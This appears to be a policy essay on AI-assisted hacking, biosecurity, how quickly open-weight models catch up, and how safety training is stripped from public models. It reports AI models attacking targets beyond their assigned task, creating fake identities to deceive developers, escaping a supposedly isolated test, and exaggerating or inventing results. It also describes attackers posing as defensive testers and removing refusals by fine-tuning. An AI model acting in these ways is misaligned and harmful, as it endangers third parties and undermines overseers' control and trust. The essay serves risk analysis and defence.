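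Anthropic expected many more fixes within the usual 90 days. But VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that by November Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings of all severities and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The true number of repairs is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some findings also need no repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In response to the May figures, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic released too little data for outsiders to judge its claims.

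The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October to give the mostly unpaid volunteers who make the repairs a break. It still published a record number of flaws in September, according to *Newsletter #017*, a first-hand account of the pause (Gascón, 2026).

Companies that own their code have done better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool based on one of its public models, customers used it to fix over 2,100 flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about fuzzers holds up best for these companies, because they can see the code, change it and pay someone to do the work. When nobody is paid to fix flaws, using AI to find them faster mostly adds to the backlog.

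In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and health systems. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best defensive tools, far more than the project's two hundred partners.

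### The hardest simulated network

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months designing, building and securing. The institute's earlier simulations contained a deliberate weakness for models to find. Zero Energy had none, and experts had reviewed its design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models nevertheless broke in on every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

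| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a much easier simulation, of a small and weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. The new models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its simulations before.

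Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. But the models had no internet access, and the institute thinks they can probably do more than the test showed.

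The result shows that careful design alone no longer protects a network, at least once an intruder is inside, though it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could rob a well-guarded bank. Another test suggests that some targets are still too difficult for these models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on real software and hardware the model succeeded in 39 per cent of hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the hardest ones.

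Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Both measures are old advice, but organisations now have much less time to follow it.

### Hurried repairs and the first wave of attacks

Installing repairs within hours is also risky, because a repair can break something else and a company in a hurry has less time to test it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike intended the update to help its software recognise new attacks, and released it widely without first trying it on a small group of customers. A defender therefore has to weigh the chance of an attack against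 the chance of shutting down its own systems.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal may not care if their AI agent crashes a hospital's network, but the hospital can't let its own agent take that chance.

For several months, defenders seemed to be ahead. Software companies released fixes at record rates, and by late September attacks had not risen comparably. At the start of November, the NCSC's chief executive noted that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The chief executive also warned that attacks could soon rise sharply.

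Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software that anyone can get, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers used no new weaknesses.

Ordinary precautions would have stopped many of the attacks, which gives some support to the case for resilience. But the victims had neglected those precautions for years, and may still neglect them if given a few more months of warning.

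### What remains physical in biology

An AI agent can carry out an entire cyberattack using only a computer, but a biological attack also requires someone to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to guard these later steps, because this protection works whether the attacker's knowledge came from an AI model or a textbook.

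Synthetic DNA is a good place to check because companies make it to order. They can compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and confirm that the customer works at a real laboratory. If an order looks suspicious, they can make a phone call instead of delivering it. The check fails if one supplier skips it or if the attacker can make DNA without a supplier. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore also want governments to track access to dangerous materials, and to ask trusted experts to try to get past the controls and report the gaps.

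If a dangerous germ does get out, defenders can't respond as quickly as a software company can. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. But Britain didn't approve the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, until December. Researchers needed the intervening months to run trials, in which they had to wait to see whether vaccinated people fell ill, and manufacturers needed them to build up production. By then the official death toll was about 1.5 million, and most of the world's people had to wait much longer for a dose. Even this response was unusually fast, and it drew on years of earlier research.

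Stockpiles are also slow to build. A mask factory needs machines and special fabric, and during an emergency every country wants them at the same time. The United States used up much of its reserve of respirator masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced them when Covid-19 arrived.

An adaptation buffer of a few months is therefore long enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders, but not to develop a vaccine and make billions of doses. For slow measures, starting earlier would help more than delaying a model's release by a few months. It also makes sense to begin with defences that don't depend on knowing the germ in advance, such as masks, disease monitoring and spare vaccine factories.

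The balance between attack and defence differs between computing and biology. A hacker can try thousands of targets at almost no cost, but a software company can send a repair to a billion devices in a day. A bioterrorist has to work slowly with materials that leave traces, but once a contagious germ is spreading, defenders have to protect people one at a time. Prevention therefore offers more in biology than it does in computing, where defenders gain more from quick repair and recovery.

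### When attackers need only one success

Stronger defences can make a successful attack much less likely, even though they can't stop everyone and, as critics of resilience often object, a single failure is enough for an attack to succeed. Suppose that 100 groups a year each attempt an attack with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If screening and policing stop half of the groups from trying, and better defences cut the others' chance to 0.2 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 10 per cent.

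But if AI then becomes so easy to get that the number of attackers grows from 50 to 500, the total is back to 63 per cent, so defences have to keep improving for as long as dangerous abilities keep spreading.

In cybersecurity, the objection also leaves out how many steps most attacks take. An intruder needs only one way in, but must then cross the rest of the network unnoticed. Claude Mythos Preview took 32 steps to break into a weakly defended network. If a security team had even a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, it would catch the intruder about 81 per cent of the time. Zero Energy had no such team, so nobody yet knows how well GPT-6.2 Astra can hide from one.

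Some attacks may do too much damage for any society to absorb. If a small group could release several highly contagious and deadly germs at once, a stock of masks would save many lives but might not save the economy that makes food and medicine. Toner concedes that her strategy may fail if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She replies that restricting access would probably still achieve less over time. That is convincing for abilities that defenders can catch up with, but when no good defence is in sight, there is a much stronger case for keeping the weights secret as long as possible, even if they eventually leak.

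Governments' record is also discouraging. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American response on resilience "underwhelming" so far, and blame a political system with too many veto points. They add that restrictions on AI companies are easier to impose because the president can often act alone. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief*, a summary of its 2026 warnings, says that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment.

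Supporters of resilience have two replies. Toner points out that local governments, companies and individuals can all do useful work without waiting for a national plan, whereas non-proliferation requires a huge amount of international coordination. Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments that don't invest now will have to take more drastic and less effective measures later. Both points are fair, but the second gives governments a reason to act without showing that they will. Poor government also counts against both strategies, because a government that can't keep its stock of masks full is unlikely to run a worldwide system of AI licences well.

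### The limits of adaptation for loss of control

Toner limits her argument to misuse because people have long dealt with criminals using new tools, and have usually adapted over time. People have no experience of machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help if such machines acted against human intentions.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems to work better than people. Governments could limit automation in the most important roles, require a person to approve certain decisions, and remove AI systems that make harmful ones. But the paper's defences also include making AI systems act as people wish even when nobody can supervise them effectively, which is alignment research. For this risk, adaptation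 therefore depends on alignment instead of replacing it.

Some defences would work against both criminals and escaped AI agents. For example, patching a server's security flaws keeps out both, provided the agent isn't clever enough to find another way in.

### What alignment research adds

Defenders have a greater need than attackers for AI they can trust. An agent that repairs a bank's software must be able to read and change that software, so it could do as much damage as an intruder if it went beyond its instructions. This is already a practical problem. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. In some cases it created fake identities to deceive software developers. These were simulations with the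 model's cyber filters switched off, but a hospital that read the results would have good reason to hesitate before giving such an agent full access to its network. Better alignment would let defenders use AI more freely, which would reduce the advantage that Chismon describes.

Alignment research also helps to stop attackers from using closed models during the buffer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time against Astra and over 99 per cent of the time against Sol. OpenAI therefore also monitors high-risk accounts more closely and applies stricter limits to them, so an attacker may lose access before the tenth attempt.

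Safeguards can also hinder defenders, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models refused many requests from security professionals. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses less often. In June Anthropic said it was not releasing models like Mythos Preview to the public because safeguards were not strong and precise enough. Researchers who make safeguards more precise can therefore allow a company to offer its best defensive model to hundreds of thousands of organisations instead of two hundred, while there is still time to repair the flaws.

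## How quickly leading capabilities reach everyone else

Defenders who use a closed model to repair flaws stay ahead only until attackers get an equally capable one. New abilities have mostly taken two to ten months to reach models that anyone can download, which is slower than the sceptic's premise that people can copy AI suggests. They have reached those models because one of a few well-funded companies chose to publish its model's weights.

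### How one developer's ability reaches others

Another developer can reproduce a leading model's capabilities by inventing the same method independently, following a published one, or training its own model on the leading model's answers. Capabilities can also spread when someone steals the model's weights or its developer gives them away.

A company can develop a capability independently more easily once it knows that another company has succeeded. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, in January 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counts 130 days between the first closed model to reach R1's score and the publication of R1's weights.

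DeepSeek also explained in a paper how it had trained R1. The model attempted maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and training made it more likely to repeat reasoning that had led to correct answers. Developers who read the paper could skip much of the trial and error, though they still needed chips, data and good engineers.

Stealing a model avoids nearly all of that work. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A spy agency that stole a leading model would presumably keep it secret, so the theft would not show up in measurements of how fast AI spreads, which cover only published models.

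Most people can't do any of these things and have to wait for an open release. A terrorist group, for example, is not going to repeat DeepSeek's experiments on thousands of chips, but it can download the resulting model.

### Distillation

Distillation is harder to spot than theft because the copier needs only to send a stronger model a great many requests, which looks like ordinary use. Training a model on the recorded answers is quicker than letting it learn by trial and error, because the stronger model supplies worked solutions from the start. On a hard programming task, a model learning by trial and error might fail hundreds of times before it finds a solution worth learning from.

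The copy is only partial, because the developer doesn't get the weights and gets little training data on subjects where the stronger model refuses requests. The stronger model's operator can also verify customers' identities, close accounts that send suspicious batches of requests, and show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. These defences don't stop all copying, since an honest business may also send millions of requests and a determined copier can spread requests over many accounts.

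The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's results in hacking tests offer some circumstantial support for the accusation, but could have other explanations.

### The British tests of July 2026

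The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares test results for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those for older closed models.

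One part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and finding flaws in programs. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

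The other part used simulated company networks. AISI gives detailed results for "The Last Ones", a 32-step network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It has about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

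AISI estimated the overall lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made the least progress.

AISI trusts the network results less than the short tasks because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against applying the result to anything but hacking.

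The study also compared the open-weight models only with closed models from February or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps as quickly.

### Kimi K3 and the models that followed

The first evidence came within weeks and suggested that they would not. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published the weights. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 software and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The table combines figures from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)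 with the closed models' ExploitBench score reported by The Decoder.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to full code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The two institutes call these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. They also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the right-hand column shows what those models can do rather than what a customer would get.

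A one-in-ten success rate is also less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Ten independent attempts would give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one complete attack, although on a real network the failed attempts might alert somebody.

Kimi K3 was much closer to the leaders in general ability. By Raschka's count, it was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why it was further behind in hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little on attacking Chrome. The results fit that explanation, but another possibility is that Moonshot hadn't put much effort into teaching the model to hack.

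Other open-weight models soon did much better. In late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model that could do this, Mythos Preview, about five months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model matched Anthropic's closed model from June on three new networks with stronger security. Moonshot had published the weights in November, again about five months after the closed model. Neither model finished AISI's hardest network.

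In June, Uren (2026) agreed in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* with the Five Eyes security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI's powerful hacking abilities could no longer be kept in friendly hands. Kimi K3's failures on Chrome in July suggest that this judgement was only a few months early.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

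Other researchers have measured the lag with other tests. Raschka uses a general index that combines many tests. The research group Epoch AI also has a general index, and its *Open-weight models* lists the findings over time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's version of the index for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Lyptus Research did the same for hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of test questions, some public and some private.

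| Source | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
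| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement is about which end date to use when measuring the lag. AISI compares release dates. Raschka counts back from the present, so his figure grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Barry also counted back from the present, in mid-October, when the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give that model a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting only to GLM-5.3's release would shorten the lag by some weeks. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro three weeks after Barry's estimate, so the figures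 of three months and six to seven months describe different models.

The lag also depends on the skill. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on an Epoch AI test of reasoning about IKEA furniture from photographs, a skill that presumably nobody has tried to restrict.

Public tests probably overstate how capable open-weight models are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, or on similar ones. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost half. Private tests may understate how capable these models are, because the people who run the tests often keep their questions secret by using outside hosts that promise to store nothing, and such a host may run the model badly.

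Old tests can also mislead, because once every model scores close to 100 per cent, the results no longer show differences in capability that may remain. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore scales scores to the best result of each period. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, almost matching the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which had been released about seven months earlier.

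Ordinary work may be a harder test than any of these. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. This is weak evidence because each model had only one attempt per task, but it suggests that a company switching from a closed model to an open-weight one might notice a bigger difference than the lag implies.

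Nearly all the estimates measure the delay from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the full delay between a laboratory achieving a capability and the public being able to download it may be longer.

A steady lag of a few months can mean a substantial difference in ability. Mozilla finds that the length of task closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). For hacking, Lyptus Research puts both the lag and the recent doubling time at 5.7 months, which makes the ratio two.

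A year after a closed model first shows a particular ability, almost anyone can probably download a model that has it. The premise about copying therefore holds up well for individual abilities but poorly for the frontier, where people who rely on open-weight models remain months behind. How much that lead matters depends on whether the leaders use the time.

### Why the same ability keeps getting cheaper

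Downloading a model is free, but training and running one cost money. Both costs fall over time for a fixed level of ability, partly because designs improve. Older language models processed a text one word at a time, which left most of a large cluster's chips idle. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, processes all the words of a training text at once. Some more recent models also use only some of their weights at each step. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights to produce each token. Chips improve too, and a newcomer can avoid the failed experiments that the first developer paid for.

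Improvements in training methods and chips combine to lower the cost of a training run quickly. Suppose that a run costs $100 million today, that better methods halve the compute it needs every eight months, and that chips provide a third more computing per dollar each year. The same run would cost about $27 million in one year and about $2 million in three. These figures leave out salaries and preliminary experiments, and some improvements help mainly very large training runs, so a small group might not save as much.

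The price of using a model has also fallen. AISI compared prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Price per task | Open-weight model | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

These are advertised prices, which can differ from the cost of the chips and electricity. Anthropic's prices may include a large margin, and DeepSeek may accept a small one to win customers, so the forty-five-fold price difference in the second row is an unreliable guide to technical progress. Closed models are getting cheaper as well. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network for less than half what its predecessor needed.

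Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year of their release. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too big for such a card, but if the pattern has held, someone with a good gaming computer can now run a model about as capable as the best ones of late 2025.

### What states can do

Few states can train a leading model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run such models, and that the cost of the leading ones multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Chinese developers are still only months behind, partly because they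 can learn from the leaders by the routes described above.

Running a model is much easier than building one. Any government with a modest data centre and a few capable engineers can host Kimi K3.1 Pro and keep its requests private. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries keep open-weight models as a reserve, since a foreign government may cut off their access to closed ones. Countries with strong intelligence services can also try to steal models they can't build.

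In the best-documented case of a state using AI for an attack, the attackers used Anthropic's coding agent rather than a stolen or downloaded model. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025, disclosed it in November and attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the operators built software to direct the agent and told it that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data. It did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few points to make decisions.

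The group targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into only a few. Most of its tools were simple and openly available, but the number of targets it could attack at once was new. The group also had to check the agent's work, because the agent exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results.

Keeping the weights secret did not stop a hostile government from using the model in this campaign, since the group opened accounts and lied. But because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could see the attacks and disrupt them. If the same group used a downloaded model on its own machines, its victims would have to notice the attacks themselves. They might well manage it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British finding from March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

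Open-weight models may already have played a part in such attacks. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported.

### What companies can do

The few companies that can train a model near the frontier decide when everyone else gets one. Money and chips are not enough to become one of these companies. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the closed leaders when it came out in December 2026, by Raschka's count. Moonshot, which has far more trouble getting chips, had been 64 days behind a month earlier. The comparison suggests that know-how matters a good deal, though Ergo may not be the best that Amazon can do.

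Thousands of ordinary companies can use the models these developers publish. They can rent chips, fine-tune a model on their own documents, or pay a hosting company for each request. Price is a large part of the appeal. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost.

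Open-weight models have also been used for defence. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight them off.

### What terrorist and criminal groups can do

A terrorist group can't train a leading model, and would need unusual luck or an insider to steal one. But it can download an open-weight model on the day of release. Renting the eighteen H100s needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro at, say, $3 per chip per hour would cost $54 an hour, or about $39,000 for a month of continuous use. The group could pay much less by sending its requests to a hosting company, though someone there might read them. It could also run a smaller, older model at home.

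An AI model can give a hacking group most of what it needs. When Firefox's developers repair a security flaw, the repair appears in the browser's public code before the update reaches users. Bogaart and colleagues report that when Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a series of these repairs, the model worked out what each had fixed and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Writing such attacks used to require rare and expensive skills. This was a controlled experiment, and a criminal would still have to lure victims, avoid detection and turn the access into money.

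Documented use of AI by terrorists is much cruder. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called it terrorism, and according to court documents he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He did not need a leading model for that research, and may not have needed AI at all.

A biological attack would require far more from the people involved. In 1993, before its sarin attacks, the cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building and harmed nobody, because it had grown a strain used in animal vaccines. A capable model might have helped the cult notice the mistake, but it could not have obtained a dangerous strain or done the laboratory work. Its advice would also have been useful only to people able to tell when it was wrong, which the spies of 2025 found difficult even with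 an agent built for their task.

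## Whether safeguards survive once a model is public

A copied model keeps its safety training, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove it. Sceptics are right that this makes most current safeguards worthless once a model is public. A few newer methods resist retraining for longer, but so far researchers have shown this only in small models and for some kinds of knowledge.

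### What each safeguard depends on

| Safeguard | What it depends on | What happens after open release |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring, identity checks, account bans | A host that keeps them running | They disappear unless a new host installs its own |
| Withdrawing a faulty model | The developer holding every copy | It becomes impossible |
| Trained refusals | Habits stored in the weights | They remain, but further training can remove them |
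| Unlearning (training a finished model to lose some knowledge) | The knowledge staying suppressed | It remains, but further training usually brings the knowledge back |
| Filtering the training data | The model never having learned the material | It remains, and someone has to teach the model what is missing |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give an example of why it matters that a developer can withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, which people now download more than three million times a month.

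Some arrangements fall between open and closed release. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few parts on its own server, lock the model to approved hardware, or encrypt it so that it accepts only requests the developer has prepared. Casper and colleagues see these mainly as trial stages before full release. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing parts. Current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

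### Why trained refusals come off

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests, but leaves in place most of the knowledge needed to answer them. Earlier research compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Someone can remove the wrapper with further training, without having to teach the model anything new.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, and removed most refusals from every one with little loss of general ability. People also do this outside laboratories. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are in circulation, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

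Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, known as tamper-resistant training, to make safeguards harder to remove. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing whenever a dangerous topic comes up. Others simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training so that the model learns to withstand it.

The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps. One likely reason is that each method prepares the model for a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can choose an attack outside that range. Methods that withstand more steps tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Little had changed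 by November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user could make to a model.

### Models that never learned the material

If suppressed knowledge keeps coming back, a developer can try to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models were identical except that some were trained on a version of the text without material related to biological weapons.

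The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The strictest version deleted every flagged document, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training text, including a lot of harmless biology. A milder version passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small AI model, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

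O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The questions were a poor test at first, because someone could get 46 per cent right by always picking the longest answer. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not suffer.

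The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training withstood. Even fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

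The experiment also had three disappointing results:

- A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held against an attacker who used more than one approach.
- O'Brien and colleagues also trained some models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. It didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.
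- Filtering doesn't seem to work for attitudes. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can remove precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, but that a model needs no particular fact to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. If that is right, filtering can't do much about loss of control, because a tendency to deceive people is more like rudeness than like a fact about viruses.

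The first of these failures is less serious than it looks, since someone who can find the right passage can also read it. Experts are also better than novices at finding and using such passages. The same may be true of models, so a model that lacks this knowledge could be less helpful than one that has it, even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

Three hundred million tokens is also a small amount, about one for every 1,800 in the models' original training. The longest attacks took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run such an attack could run it for longer at little extra cost. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The set of harmless questions and documents they used cost its creators more than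 $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

### Newer attempts

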